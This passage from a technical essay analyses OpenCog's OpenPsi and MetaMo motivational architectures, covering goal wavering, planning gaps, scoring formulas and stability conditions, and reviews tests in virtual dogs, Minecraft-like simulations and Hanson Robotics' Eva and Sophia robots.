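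Their requirement of causal influence covers the control loop and the effect of changing a need. Persistence also matters, and a single trial would miss it. If an agent estimated its need for affiliation from scratch with each message, changing the estimate could change its reply, but the need could never build up over a week without contact. The requirement does not cover whether the agent has alternatives to choose between. An agent could have persistent variables that are causally connected to its choices but rarely encounter a situation in which they change which action it chooses. Learning from outcomes seems less essential to governing behavior. A robot with fixed rules that reliably turns to the charger as its battery runs down is acting on a need, even if it never improves.

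Mikeda and Goertzel's own formulas meet the requirement only in part. Their agent blends its fast and slow decision methods:

preference = λ × fast preference + (1 − λ) × slow preference

The fast method depends on need by definition, because it serves the most pressing need. The slow method gives each goal a weight, but how an urge changes that weight is not specified. If a programmer kept the weights constant, a stronger need would not change the slow method's scores through the weights.

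It is clearer how modulators affect the choice here than in Leung's cycle, because λ, the weight on the fast method, rises with arousal and urgency and falls when the situation requires careful thought. Suppose the fast method gives the action "empathize" a preference of 0.9 and the slow method gives it 0.3. The blended preference is 0.42 when λ is 0.2 and 0.78 when λ is 0.8. The formula therefore predicts that raising arousal alone would make the agent empathize more often. A developer could test this prediction, but Mikeda and Goertzel do not present a complete implemented system.

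## Several goals at once and plans of several steps

An agent that picks one rule per cycle does one thing at a time and does not plan ahead, but many ordinary tasks require more. In the discussion that CICS-Oleg started, Vepstas listed doing several tasks at once among OpenPsi's difficulties. Vepstas contrasted standing on one leg while rubbing your belly, which splits easily into separate parts, with raising your hand while scratching your knee, which does not.

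For the first task, a robot could run two independent selectors, one for its legs and one for its arms. In the second, both parts need an arm, and independent selectors might choose the same one. Even if they choose different arms, the robot has to bend down to scratch the knee, which changes how it has to hold the other arm up. The software has to evaluate both parts together before it starts either.

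Developers could get around this by writing a single rule with a compound action. That works for combinations they think of in advance, but the number of rules grows quickly. Ten gestures and ten spoken lines need 20 rules if the robot can combine them freely, and 100 if each pair needs its own rule.

For social robots, Mikeda and Goertzel suggest running a dialogue loop and a bodily loop in parallel, both under the same top-level goals. A robot could then wave while it talks. The hand and the knee would still be a problem, because both belong to the bodily loop.

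### Wavering between two goals

Two goals can also compete for the agent's time. Suppose a robot always acts on its strongest urge. Its hunger is 0.50 and its thirst is 0.49, food and water are ten steps apart, and each bite or sip lowers the matching urge by 0.05. Both urges grow equally while it walks, so walking doesn't change which is stronger. After one bite, thirst is stronger, so the robot walks to the water. After one sip, hunger is stronger, so it walks back, and it continues this way, taking ten steps between mouthfuls.

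A selection threshold prevents this. At 0.2, the robot would take five bites before leaving for the water.

OpenPsi's random draw can cause wavering even when no need changes. Suppose a charger is ten steps to the robot's left and a visitor is ten steps to its right. The charging and greeting rules have equal weights, and the software draws again after every step. The robot then wanders left and right at random and needs 100 steps on average to reach either one. Persistence shortens the trip considerably:

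| Chance of keeping the current goal at each step | Average steps to reach the charger or the visitor |
|---|---|
| 50% | 100 |
| 67% | 55 |
| 90% | 20 |
| 100% | 10 |

To have a 90 percent chance of keeping the current goal over an equally weighted rival, the software would multiply the current goal's weight by nine. A rival whose weight then rose ninefold would have an even chance of being chosen, so the robot could still respond to an emergency. In describing how OpenPsi weighted its rules, Leung mentions no such multiplier.

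### What OpenPsi could plan

Now suppose the charger is behind a closed door. The charging rule does not apply, because its context requires a charger within reach. Opening the door does not restore energy, so no rule links it to the energy goal unless a developer has written one. A planner would find the connection by working backwards. The robot must be at the charger to charge, must go through the door to get there, and must open the door to go through it.

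In May 2020, Goertzel told a student, qwerty mnbvc, that OpenPsi did no planning "except at the trivial level". OpenCog had once had a separate module, OCPlanner, for goal planning, which means finding a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a desired one. Goertzel wrote that OCPlanner had been deprecated "a while ago and not yet replaced". The student credited it to a developer named Shujing Ke but had found no papers about it, and the replies did not explain its method.

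OpenPsi could not connect variables from one rule to the next, so a multi-step plan could not ensure that the block a robot picked up was the one it later put down. When Vepstas raised this in 2018, another developer replied that OpenCog's rule engine could handle it. Vepstas agreed and said OpenPsi only needed to select a class of rules, not chain them. But the engine had seemed like overkill when Vepstas was coordinating a few chat rules with movement. Belayneh also warned that rules written by GHOST could contain conditions the engine did not support, though Geisweiller thought it might still work.

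A user who joined the 2020 discussion that September had tried planning with the rule engine and run into a different problem. The test was the "blocks world", a standard exercise in which an agent stacks blocks. Once block A is on block B, B is no longer "clear", meaning that it has something on top of it. The engine stored the statement that B was not clear in the AtomSpace and could not remove it, so the planner would still find it even if a later step took A off. The user suggested creating a new context for each action, so that a statement would apply only to its own stage of the plan.

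Vepstas offered another approach, a new program that generates networks. A user gives it starting points and end points, and it adds pieces until every open connection has a partner of the right type. For example, "I am on this side of the doorway" and "the other side is free" could be open connections, and "try opening the door" could be a piece that joins them. The program was at version 0.1. Vepstas expected the doorway demonstration to work but had not yet written it.

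An outside team, Thiella, Tosello and Pagello, got further with an ordinary search. In *A first approach to AGI-based Robot Task Planning*, they added a planner to OpenCog for a robot arm that picks up, places, stacks and unstacks objects. The planner starts from a copy of the AtomSpace that describes the scene. It finds every action possible there, makes a new copy for each result, and repeats this until one copy matches the goal. It abandons any branch that repeats a situation. Because each possible future has its own copy, a block can be clear in one and covered in another.

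The team tested it on an assembly job with five machine parts, represented by colored cubes. A person told the robot in English about parts it could not see. The program took 120 seconds and 5,000 iterations to find a correct plan of ten actions. Two other planners were faster: Fast-Forward, which is well established, took 0.006 seconds, and SMTPlan took about 18 seconds. Thiella and colleagues reply that these planners need a complete formal description of the problem, whereas theirs can fill gaps by asking a person. That is convenient, but it doesn't explain why the search was slow, and a program could translate the person's answers into a formal description for a faster planner. Their system had no demands or urges, since the person supplied the goal.

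ROCCA could join its learned rules into plans of several steps, but Geisweiller and Yusuf have it carry out only the first action of a plan before choosing again. This lets the agent respond if, for example, the key in the Minecraft test is gone. But the agent is not committed to the rest of the plan, and it chooses partly at random. Since it had only one goal, it could switch between plans but not between needs. With two needs of similar strength, it could waver like the robot between the charger and the visitor.

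### MetaMo's joint state

Later designs approach the problem through the stability of the agent's whole motivational state. Lian and Goertzel presented one of them, MetaMo, in 2025. Mikeda and Goertzel, who build on it, describe its state as a pair:

X = G × M

The agent's state consists of its goals, G, and its modulators, M. In each cycle, the agent first appraises what the situation means for this state and then makes a decision. MetaMo combines the two steps into one update, F.

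Two "overgoals" sit above the ordinary goals. Individuation favors continuity, safety limits and a stable identity, while transcendence favors exploration and change. They are meant to counteract each other, because an agent with only individuation would become rigid and one with only transcendence would become reckless.

To keep the state stable, MetaMo requires that for any two states x and y:

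d(F(x), F(y)) ≤ c × d(x, y) + ε, with c < 1

Here d is the distance between two states, c is a shrinking factor and ε is an allowance for error. If ε were zero and c were 0.8, every update would shrink the distance between two states by at least a fifth. By the contraction mapping theorem, the agent would then end up in the same state wherever it started, as long as the situation didn't change. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) had already based an account of stable goals on this theorem.

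The error allowance weakens the guarantee. With c at 0.8 and ε at 0.05, the largest gap that the condition permits changes as follows:

| Updates | Gap starts at 1 | Gap starts at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| 20 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Both columns approach ε / (1 − c) = 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25. A large difference must therefore shrink, but a difference of 0.01 may grow 25-fold. On a scale where two goals have weights of 0.50 and 0.49, a difference of 0.25 is more than enough to change which one comes first.

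Mikeda and Goertzel say that the condition prevents small disturbances from causing large differences in behavior within a few cycles. But the condition limits differences between states, and two nearly identical states can still produce different actions when two options are almost tied. Whether the guarantee extends to behavior depends on how the agent chooses its actions.

### Scoring an action against every goal

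In the 2026 design, the agent scores each possible action against all its goals at once:

score(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × (Πⱼ Cᵢⱼ)^(1/pᵢ) × Πₖ (1 − Dᵢₖ)

Here w is the weight of goal i, each C is a consideration in favor of the action, p is the number of these considerations, and each D is an objection. I assume that w, C and D all range from 0 to 1.

The software takes the geometric mean of the considerations for a goal. Considerations of 0.9 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.3, compared with an ordinary average of 0.5, so a weak consideration lowers the result more than it would in an ordinary average. The software then reduces the result for each objection and adds up the results for all the goals.

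The sum favors actions that serve several goals moderately well. Suppose ResearchAgent, Mikeda and Goertzel's example of a research assistant, gives equal weight to competence, uncertainty reduction and legitimacy. Searching the literature immediately might rate 0.8 for competence and 0.2 for each of the others, which averages 0.4. Asking a clarifying question might rate 0.6 for all three, which averages 0.6, so the agent would ask the question, whereas it would start the search if it considered only competence.

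Mikeda and Goertzel also say that the objections give "veto-like force" to strong concerns, especially about legitimacy or safety. The formula does not guarantee this, because an objection reduces only the term for its own goal. Suppose a student asks CompanionAgent, their meditation guide, whether meditation can replace prescribed medicine. The agent can reassure the student that it can, or set a boundary and refer the student to a doctor. With invented ratings, the scores are:

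| Action | Nurturing (weight 0.6) | Legitimacy (weight 0.4) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reassure | 0.9, no objection | 0.5, objection of 1 | 0.54 + 0 = 0.54 |
| Set a boundary | 0.3, no objection | 0.8, no objection | 0.18 + 0.32 = 0.50 |

The agent reassures the student despite the strongest possible objection, because the objection removes only the 0.20 that legitimacy would have contributed and does not change the 0.54 from nurturing. An objection can lower an action's score by at most the weight of the goal it belongs to.

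A programmer could create a real veto by entering the same objection under every goal or by applying it to the total, and reassurance would then score zero. But an absolute veto can be too strong. In *Wild Times in the AGI Lab*, Goertzel imagines a robber who points a gun at someone and asks how much money they have. The victim hands over the dollar in their wallet and does not mention the five hundred hidden in their pants. An absolute objection to deception would forbid this, so the programmer would have to decide which objections should be absolute.

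### Blending fast and slow choices

Even an objection that sets the score to zero might not stop an action, because this kind of scoring belongs to the slow decision method, which the agent blends with the fast one. The weight on the fast method is:

λ = σ(α × urgency + β × arousal − γ × resolution need)

The function σ is the logistic curve, so λ stays between 0 and 1. Resolution need is the pressure to think carefully, and it rises with ambiguity, uncertainty and risks to legitimacy. The constants α, β and γ set the weight of each influence.

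In one of Mikeda and Goertzel's examples, the fast method favors empathizing with a distressed student, while the slow method favors empathizing and then guiding the student's breathing. Suppose the fast method gives these actions preferences of 0.7 and 0.3, and the slow method gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The agent chooses the two-step action if λ is below 0.6. With all three constants at 1, urgency at 0.4, arousal at 0.7 and resolution need at 0.8, λ is 0.57 and the agent takes both steps. If urgency rises to 1, λ becomes 0.71 and the agent only empathizes.

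With these constants and inputs between 0 and 1, λ never falls below 0.27. An action that the slow method rates at zero and the fast method at 0.9 would therefore keep a preference of at least 0.24. A risk to legitimacy lowers λ and so reduces this preference, but a programmer who wants a dependable veto would have to remove forbidden actions before blending the two ratings.

### Limiting the change per step

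At the end of each turn, the agent moves only part of the way from its old state, x, to the new state that the turn calls for, x*:

next x = (1 − α) × x + α × x*

This α is separate from the constant in the previous formula. Individuation lowers it and transcendence raises it, and the program keeps it between 0 and 1. The state moves a fifth of the way when α is 0.2 and the whole way when α is 1, where the formula no longer limits the change. The agent also applies this step after it has acted, so the limit cannot moderate the action it has just taken.

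Changing the state in smaller steps does not necessarily stop a robot from wavering between goals. Suppose the state is a single number, and the robot serves its need for energy when the number is above 0.5 and its need for affiliation when it is below. Serving energy makes that need less pressing, so the target x* becomes 0.375. Serving affiliation makes x* 0.625. If α is 0.2, the state moves a fifth of the way to x* each turn. It settles into alternating between about 0.514 and 0.486, so the robot changes goals every turn.

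This robot satisfies MetaMo's condition with c = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, as before. The gap between two states on the same side of 0.5 shrinks by a fifth. Two states on opposite sides have different targets, but that adds at most 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 to the gap, which equals the error allowance ε. The condition therefore keeps the swings small, but they can still change the robot's behavior. A selection threshold would help more. If the robot kept serving energy until the state fell below 0.4, and affiliation until it rose above 0.6, it would stay with each goal for about ten turns.

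### How much of the new design exists

Mikeda and Goertzel call their paper an architectural synthesis with partial formalization, and they present no complete implementation. They acknowledge that they have not finished the mathematical connection between the scoring rule and MetaMo's stability guarantee. This gap matters because a choice that flips at a tie can use up the whole error allowance, as the wavering robot example shows.

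Planning is unfinished too. The step that generates possible actions would combine stored action patterns, memories, suggestions from a language model, and PLN reasoning backwards from a goal. Mikeda and Goertzel say they specify what this step should produce more than how it should work. A robot facing the closed door would need this step, because the scoring formula can only compare plans the robot has already generated.

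Some code for MetaMo exists. *About MeTTaMo (Motivational framework)*, a notice on the forum for OpenCog's successor Hyperon, points to a repository with code and a user's guide. singnet's *MetaMo Prototype* is an experimental assistant that uses a language model to rate a request for qualities such as urgency and ambiguity. Its engine keeps goals, "anti-goals" and modulators from one turn to the next and scores seven actions, including answering, asking for clarification and breaking the task into steps. The search and verification actions return only simulated results.

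The prototype has a setting for persistence, called "intent_margin", that requires a new action to lead by an extra margin before the assistant switches to it. The setting applies only to certain kinds of actions, so it is narrower than Psi theory's selection threshold, which protects a goal. Developers can replay scripted conversations to check for oscillation as they adjust the margin, but singnet does not report how often the assistant oscillates with or without it.

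## Tests in virtual pets and game characters

Three years before the first paper on OpenPsi, Goertzel's company Novamente was testing artificial motives in virtual dogs. The dogs lived in Second Life, an online world that people explore through characters called avatars. An older rule system, not OpenPsi, controlled them. The tests are still useful for judging OpenPsi because the developers put dogs with different settings into similar situations and watched what each one did.

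### Teaching a dog to sit

Goertzel, Pennachin and de Souza (2008), in *An Inferential Dynamics Approach to Personality and Emotion Driven Behavior Determination for Virtual Animals*, call the dogs' software the Virtual Animal Brain. It was a simplified version of the Novamente Cognition Engine, the system that preceded OpenCog. People spoke to the dogs in a small subset of English and taught them by acting out behaviors for them to imitate, telling them how well they had done, or correcting their movements during an attempt.

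*Virtual pets that can learn* (2010), a news story about the dogs, describes a man telling one of them to sit. The dog tilts its head, and when he repeats the command, it lies down. He says "No!", sits down himself and tells the dog to try. The dog sits, and he praises it.

To learn a trick, the software searched for a procedure, a small program that would produce the right behavior. It used the teacher's example to estimate how good each candidate was, and the teacher's praise or criticism to rate the ones the dog tried. The software could check hundreds of candidates against a single demonstration, whereas a teacher would soon tire of rating that many attempts. Developers could choose either hill-climbing or an evolutionary method for the search.

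The dogs learned to fetch and deliver objects, go to particular places and perform dances. The software stored these tricks as procedures. The developers had written a separate set of rules by hand to link personality, emotion and behavior, so teaching could not change a dog's motives or what made it angry.

### Rules for a dog's temper

When nobody was giving it orders, a dog followed these handwritten rules. The rules used a list of emotions from a theory by the psychologists Andrew Ortony, Gerald Clore and Allan Collins. The software had a separate variable for each emotion, which is the approach that Psi theory avoids. Each dog also had numbers for traits such as aggressiveness, curiosity, playfulness, fearfulness and obedience, and for how prone it was to emotions such as resentment or pride.

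The rules below applied in proportion to a dog's aggressiveness.

| Condition | Result | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The dog is near someone who is not a friend | It gets angry at that person | High |
| It is angry at someone | It barks at that person | Very high |
| It is angry at someone | It nips that person | Middle |
| It is angry and barks | It becomes happy | High |
| It is neither happy nor angry | It becomes bored | High |
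| It is bored | It becomes angry | Low |

When several rules supported the same action, the software merged their values into one. Multiplying the values of a rule's conditions would have put rules with many conditions at a disadvantage. Two conditions at 0.7 each would give 0.49, while four would give only 0.24. The developers therefore added a scaling step to compensate for the number of conditions.

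A dog could also have a goal, such as feeling excited. The software then looked for actions that affected that emotion directly or through one intermediate rule, and estimated how likely each was to achieve the goal in the current situation. A bored, aggressive dog whose goal was happiness might become angry and then bark to cheer itself up, although no single rule described that sequence.

Like OpenPsi, this way of choosing weighs a context, an action and a goal, but the goal here is an emotion, while in OpenPsi it serves a demand. According to *Virtual pets that can learn*, the developers had also programmed the dogs to get hungry and thirsty. Psi theory starts from needs like these, but many games had given characters hunger without using Dörner's theory.

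The developers created five dogs and described how some of them reacted to an attack by an avatar or to a new object, such as a ball.

| Dog | Personality | Reaction to an attack | Reaction to a new object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diablo | Aggressive | Bites back immediately | – |
| Maxie | Curious and fearless | Runs away, then bites back after a second attack | Leaves her owner to investigate |
| Bob | Fearful | Runs away both times | – |
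| Princess | Fearful but curious | – | Investigates once her owner walks near it |
| Sleepy | Very calm | – | Stays with the owner, even after the owner throws it |

Goertzel, Pennachin and de Souza attribute these differences to the personality settings. If the situations were otherwise the same, the settings changed what the dogs did as well as how they appeared to feel. The labels don't always fit the behavior well, since the "fearless" Maxie runs from the first attack. The examples are anecdotes, and the developers do not report how often each dog behaved this way. They wrote that the real test would come when customers met the animals, and that they still had to design more objective measures.

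### When OpenPsi took over

Novamente's code then became part of OpenCog, which also took up the idea of virtual dogs. In a 2009 article, OpenCog announced RexPets, virtual pets that would bring the approach of the Second Life dogs to a virtual world called realXtend. Each pet's spontaneous behavior would come from its personality and from uncertain logic rules about how dogs behave.

The next version was the PetBrain, which ran on OpenCog and controlled a dog in two virtual worlds, realXtend and Multiverse. *A General Intelligence Oriented Architecture for Embodied Natural Language Processing*, by Goertzel, Pennachin and colleagues, describes how it handled simple English. When told that there was a tree and a ball, and then told to "grab it", the dog chose the ball because the PetBrain's knowledge ruled out grabbing a tree.

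The dog could also answer questions about its own feelings, such as happiness or fear. For a yes-or-no question, the software searched its memory for a match and answered "yes" if it found one and "no" otherwise. An answer to "Are you afraid?" would therefore show what the software had stored about fear, but not whether that fear could make the dog run away.

In the same paper, Goertzel and colleagues call the PetBrain's motivational architecture "overly specialized" for a virtual dog and plan to replace it with one based on Bach's MicroPsi. The change came between 2009 and 2011. The paper cites work from 2009, so the older system was still in use that year or later, and OpenPsi was already controlling characters in a game world when Cai, Goertzel and Geisweiller introduced it in 2011.

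| Date | Characters | Software | Source of their motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Dogs in Second Life | Virtual Animal Brain | Handwritten rules for emotion and personality |
| 2009 | RexPets in realXtend (announced) | OpenCog | Personality and uncertain logic rules |
| 2009 or later | Dog in Multiverse and realXtend | PetBrain, on OpenCog | A simple system specialized for dogs |
| By 2011 | Characters in a game world | OpenCog with OpenPsi | Demands, urges and modulators |

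OpenPsi replaced its predecessor in a new project with new characters. None of these accounts mentions it being installed in the Second Life dogs, so the dogs' tricks and tempers are not evidence for OpenPsi. Customers may not have tested the PetBrain much either. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) still lists its release in an online children's game, planned for April 2010, as upcoming.

### The simulations of 2012 and 2013

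The same CV lists a partnership on game AI with Hong Kong Polytechnic University. The university's list of research includes two journal papers on OpenPsi's emotional model, both with Zhenhua Cai as first author and Goertzel as a coauthor. In the abstract of the 2012 paper, Cai and colleagues report simulations in which an agent's emotions emerged from its interaction with its environment. In the 2013 abstract, they report putting a virtual robot through three scenarios in a game world inspired by Minecraft, a game in which players explore and build with blocks. They conclude that the robot's emotions "fit quite well" with the circumstances.

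The abstracts do not list the robot's demands or actions, describe the three scenarios or give any measurements. Goertzel and colleagues later described Cai's early work on OpenPsi as involving simple virtual agents that explored a simulated 3D world, which suggests that the tasks were modest. The two papers share five authors and appeared six months apart, so they may draw on some of the same simulations, and counting them as independent confirmations would be risky.

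The emotions "emerged" only in the sense that programmers wrote rules connecting needs to urges and urges to modulators, rather than a separate instruction for each emotion.

This limits what a good fit can show. If a formula raises activation when needs go unmet, activation will rise when the robot starves, and a graph of it confirms that the program works as written. That is worth checking because programs often have bugs, but it is weak support for the theory behind the formula. The theory would have stronger support if the formulas produced a sensible reaction to a situation the developers had not considered when they set the numbers.

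Someone also has to decide what counts as a fit. A robot that stops moving next to a cliff might be afraid or might have nothing to do. If the model's builders decide after seeing the curves, they can find a suitable emotion for almost any result. They could avoid this by writing down the expected emotion before each run. They could also describe the situation, without the curves, to people who know nothing about the model and ask what the robot should be feeling.

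### Lewis's phases of emotion

Both papers also use a theory by the developmental psychologist Marc Lewis to examine how the robot's emotions changed over time. Lewis treats an emotional episode as the behavior of a system with many interacting parts. In the trigger phase, an event disturbs a fairly stable state. In the self-amplification phase, a person's emotion and their interpretation of the event strengthen each other. For example, someone who hears a noise at night becomes anxious, and the anxiety makes the next creak sound like a footstep, which makes them more anxious. In the self-stabilization phase, opposing influences slow the growth, and the person settles into a new state, such as lying awake and listening.

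A phase transition is a shift from one stable state to another, named by analogy with water freezing. In the 2012 abstract, Cai and colleagues report "hints" of such transitions, including all three phases. In the 2013 abstract, they report "evidences" of them, but do not explain the stronger wording or how they decided where one phase ended and the next began.

OpenPsi could in principle produce self-amplification. For example, a threat might lower a robot's resolution level, so that the robot overlooks a safe ledge. Its failure to escape would then lower its competence, which would make the threat seem worse. But a curve that starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off does not show that this happened, because a system without such a loop can produce the same shape.

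Suppose a boulder appears and stays in view. At each step, the robot's estimate of the danger moves 30 percent of the way from its current value to its maximum of 1. The robot's activation lags behind, moving 30 percent of the way to the current estimate at each step. Activation starts at zero on this invented scale and does not affect the danger estimate.

| Step | Estimated danger | Activation | Rise in activation since the previous step |
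|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

On a graph, the change in activation resembles Lewis's three phases. The boulder triggers a change, the change speeds up, and activation then settles near its maximum. The curve has this shape only because one gradual process follows another, without any self-amplification. Gradual change is normal for modulators in the Psi family of models.

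If the boulder were removed after the first step, activation in this example would reach only about 0.13 and then fade. If the robot's fear and its interpretation of danger were strengthening each other enough, activation would keep rising for a while after the boulder was gone. A developer could also break the suspected loop, for example by holding the competence value constant, and check whether the acceleration disappears. Such tests would be much better evidence of self-amplification than the shape of a curve.

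Even a successful test would show only how an emotion changes over time. Fear and the estimate of danger, both internal variables, might keep raising each other without affecting the robot's behavior, so that it went on laying blocks.

### Whether the emotions changed what the robot did

Suppose two robots have the same demands and formulas, but activation makes one move faster, while the other only displays its activation level on a screen. When the boulder appears, both show the same sudden rise in activation. Their levels differ only later, if the first robot gets out of the way sooner. So a report that the emotions suited the situation could be true of both robots.

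The claim that OpenPsi's emotions affected behavior therefore needs a comparison, and Cai and colleagues mention none in either abstract. They don't mention a robot without OpenPsi, a run with the modulators switched off, ratings by people or a task score. The papers may include a control experiment that the abstracts omit, but the abstracts' conclusions concern how emotions emerge and change over time, not what the robot achieved because of them. Cai and colleagues describe the model as covering both the generation and the function of emotion. Plausible curves can help assess how the model generates emotion, but testing the function of emotion requires comparing behavior with and without it.

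Dörner and Starker had already made this kind of comparison. *Should successful agents have Emotions?* compared a Psi model's behavior with and without emotions to find out whether emotions help solve problems. OpenPsi's developers could have done the same in their game world by keeping the demands and urges but holding each modulator constant.

The choice of that value matters. A robot with its activation fixed at the minimum might hardly move, and an ordinary robot would easily outlast it. This would show only that some activation is necessary. A fairer test would fix each modulator at its average from normal runs, or at whatever constant works best, and then compare how long the robots survive. If robots with well-chosen constants survived just as long, changing the modulators would add little in that world, even if their curves looked lifelike.

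A separate run should test the demands. Suppose the normal robot survives for 500 steps on average, one with fixed modulators for 480, and one that chooses randomly among the available actions for 100. Most of the benefit would then come from something other than the modulators, which could be the urges or good handwritten rules. Setting all the urges to the same constant would separate their effects. A few hundred runs in a simple game world would be enough to replace these invented numbers with real ones, and a simulation is far easier to repeat than a trial with a physical robot.

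For a game character, survival may matter less than whether players find it believable, and developers need to ask people to find that out. *Improving Humanness of Virtual Agents and Users' Cooperation through Emotions* (2019) reports a study of a different emotional agent, based on the same theory of emotions as the Second Life dogs. In it, 117 people played a simple game with a virtual woman named Aria, in which they could cooperate or look after their own interests. Their bonus depended on their total score, so their choices could affect how much they earned. The researchers examined how Aria's emotions affected how human she seemed and how much people cooperated.

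A similar study of OpenPsi could have replaced the developers' impression of a good fit with players' opinions. It would not have shown what controlled the character, because people can find a well-written script convincing, and a robot that acts on its needs at every step can still be inexpressive. Developers would need the ratings to judge the character's appeal, and the runs with fixed modulators and urges to find out why it acted as it did.

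OpenCog's later work in Minecraft took other approaches. In 2015, Sheneman's *Embodiment in the Minecraft Virtual World* proposed a new interface that would let OpenCog find paths, build and handle objects in the game. Sheneman planned to test it with a newly written decision-making program. OpenCog describes ROCCA, which had no urges or modulators, as a different combination of components. The conversational design of 2026 brings urges and modulators back, but Mikeda and Goertzel caution that it is not a direct port of earlier OpenPsi software. Even a strong result from the game world would therefore have to be repeated with the new agents before it could count in their favor.

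## Use in Hanson Robotics' Eva and Sophia

Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company that makes humanoid robots with expressive faces, had several control programs for its robots and switched between them to suit the occasion. OpenPsi could affect a robot's behavior only when the program containing it was running.

### The layers of control

The lowest layer moved the face and body. Hanson Robotics' HEAD (Hanson Environment for Application Development) software played animations such as a smile or a nod, and neural networks helped with vision and lifelike movement. The software could also copy the expression of the person facing the robot, which does not require a motivational system like OpenPsi.

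Another program had to supply the robot's words. In a 2018 article about Sophia, the company's best-known robot, Goertzel describes three systems the team had used for this. The first was a "timeline editor", in which someone set out a speech in advance, sometimes for interviews with questions agreed beforehand. The second was a chatbot, which picked replies from a large stock of templates to suit the conversation, and occasionally took one from the internet or generated one at random. The third was OpenCog, which was still mostly a research project. Most of Sophia's public appearances used the timeline editor or the chatbot.

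OpenPsi was part of OpenCog, but a robot could run OpenCog without using OpenPsi for anything important. Goertzel gives two examples from 2016, neither of which required a demand or an urge. Sophia held a conversation at an AGI conference using statistical models trained on Philip K. Dick's novels, and another robot, Han, worked through simple syllogisms with PLN, OpenCog's reasoning system. Goertzel calls Han's logic trivial and says the exercise was mostly about connecting the systems.

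People also helped with control by writing the scripts, choosing which program to run and watching the robot during sessions, ready to step in.

| Date | Use | What chose the words or actions | OpenPsi's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Eva's response to spoken commands | A small improvised rule engine | Planned replacement for that engine |
| September 2017 | Loving AI pilot with Sophia | A chatbot-type script | Developers had extended it but not fully integrated it |
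| Up to 2018 | Most of Sophia's public appearances | A timeline or a chatbot | None described |
| 2018 | Larger meditation study with Sophia | OpenCog | Probably selected rules |
| Around 2019 | Research, trials and some public events | GHOST, connected to HEAD | Selected rules written in GHOST |

### Eva, the prototype of 2016

OpenCog's developers used a character called Eva to combine conversation with movement. Eva's expressions and gestures were animations in Blender, a 3D graphics program. Hanson Robotics commissioned the work for use in Sophia and its other robots, according to *World Models*.

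When someone told Eva to "turn to the left", the software analyzed the sentence's grammar. Handwritten rules translated the sentence into a simplified description of the request, and further rules turned that into an instruction in a "control language", which had only a few words and strict limits on how they could combine. The software then played the animation and updated Eva's self-model, a stored description of the robot's state.

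The control language removed ambiguities found in English, where "look" has different meanings in "look left" and "look happy". A direction could only follow a verb for turning or looking, and an expression could only follow the verb for facial animations, so every valid instruction had one meaning. This suits a robot that follows commands, but it left a motivational system with no alternatives to choose between.

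OpenPsi was meant to influence what Eva did after hearing a sentence, and an "Action Orchestrator" was meant to settle conflicts between actions. The orchestrator was unfinished, and the prototype always carried out the requested action "without question", so Eva could not have refused or delayed a command because of other needs, however urgent.

The self-model also could not handle refusals correctly. A separate rule recorded each new expression or direction whether or not Eva carried out the action, which *World Models* describes as a bug. The bug did little harm while Eva obeyed every command, but if OpenPsi had rejected a request to smile, Eva would still have recorded a smile and could have reported one when asked.

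The self-model also had an entry for Eva's "current emotional state", though *World Models* says "current facial expression" would be a more accurate name. Other entries recorded whether Eva was awake, asleep or bored, and whether the last thing it heard was friendly. Eva's model of the world listed the faces its camera could see and their positions. The software used this list to detect when someone arrived or left and to pick a face to glance at. These entries could all influence behavior, but none was a demand with a level and a target range.

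*World Models* suggests that psi rules already controlled some of Eva's other behavior, or that the developers expected them to soon. It refers to default behavior "as computed by psi-rules". It also lists improvements the developers wanted, such as having the robot greet people it recognized with one of three or four animations "depending on psi", and answer "Why did you smile?" by explaining OpenPsi's recent decisions.

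In a 2018 discussion that CICS-Oleg started, Vepstas recalled coordinating conversation and movement with only "a small handful of rules". He still wanted to expand the Eva prototype to find the "natural" places to connect OpenPsi, GHOST and the reasoning system. He added that having to make the whole robot work imposed discipline on otherwise theoretical debates.

One such lesson concerned the software that translated English into logic for PLN. It gave very different results for "Look to the left!" and "Look leftwards!", so the developers wrote their own translation rules for the prototype instead. Eva's reasoning and movement therefore needed different representations of the same sentence. A robot meant to reason about which movement would satisfy a need would have had to connect the two representations.

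### The Loving AI pilot

In September 2017, the Loving AI project tested Sophia as a meditation guide with ten people in Hong Kong. Goertzel and colleagues wanted to know whether talking to a robot designed to seem loving would change how people felt.

Each participant put on a chest strap to record their heartbeat and completed questionnaires about their background, feelings of love, mood and resilience. They then spent 10 to 15 minutes with only Sophia and a videographer present. The robot talked with them about awareness and consciousness and led them through meditation, visualization and relaxation exercises. Afterwards they repeated the questionnaires on love, mood and resilience. The researchers also planned to have independent reviewers rate the participants' emotions from the videos.

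In the preliminary results, participants reported more loving feelings, especially toward robots, and a more pleasant mood. Their hearts also beat more slowly. Their reported arousal did not change. Goertzel and colleagues found this reassuring because they would have suspected participants of trying to please them if every measure had improved. This is weak reassurance, since someone trying to please the researchers after a relaxation exercise would have no reason to report more arousal. The preliminary results do not include resilience.

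The study had no matched controls, and Goertzel and colleagues call its results inconclusive. Sitting quietly for ten minutes could slow a person's heart without any robot. One participant had written "AI IS FAKE" on his first questionnaire and said afterwards that he felt disconnected from Sophia, yet his heart slowed and his reported feelings of love rose. Julia Mossbridge, one of the project's leaders, took this as a sign that the robot had affected him against his will, but the exercises could have had the same effect if a recording had led them.

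An engineer programmed the robot to mirror facial expressions the day before the study began, and a teammate added blink mirroring the night before the last three sessions. Mossbridge reports that the last participants felt the strongest connection with the robot. Three people are too few to show that blinking caused this, but the developers attributed it to imitation, which a robot can do without needing company or caring about the person.

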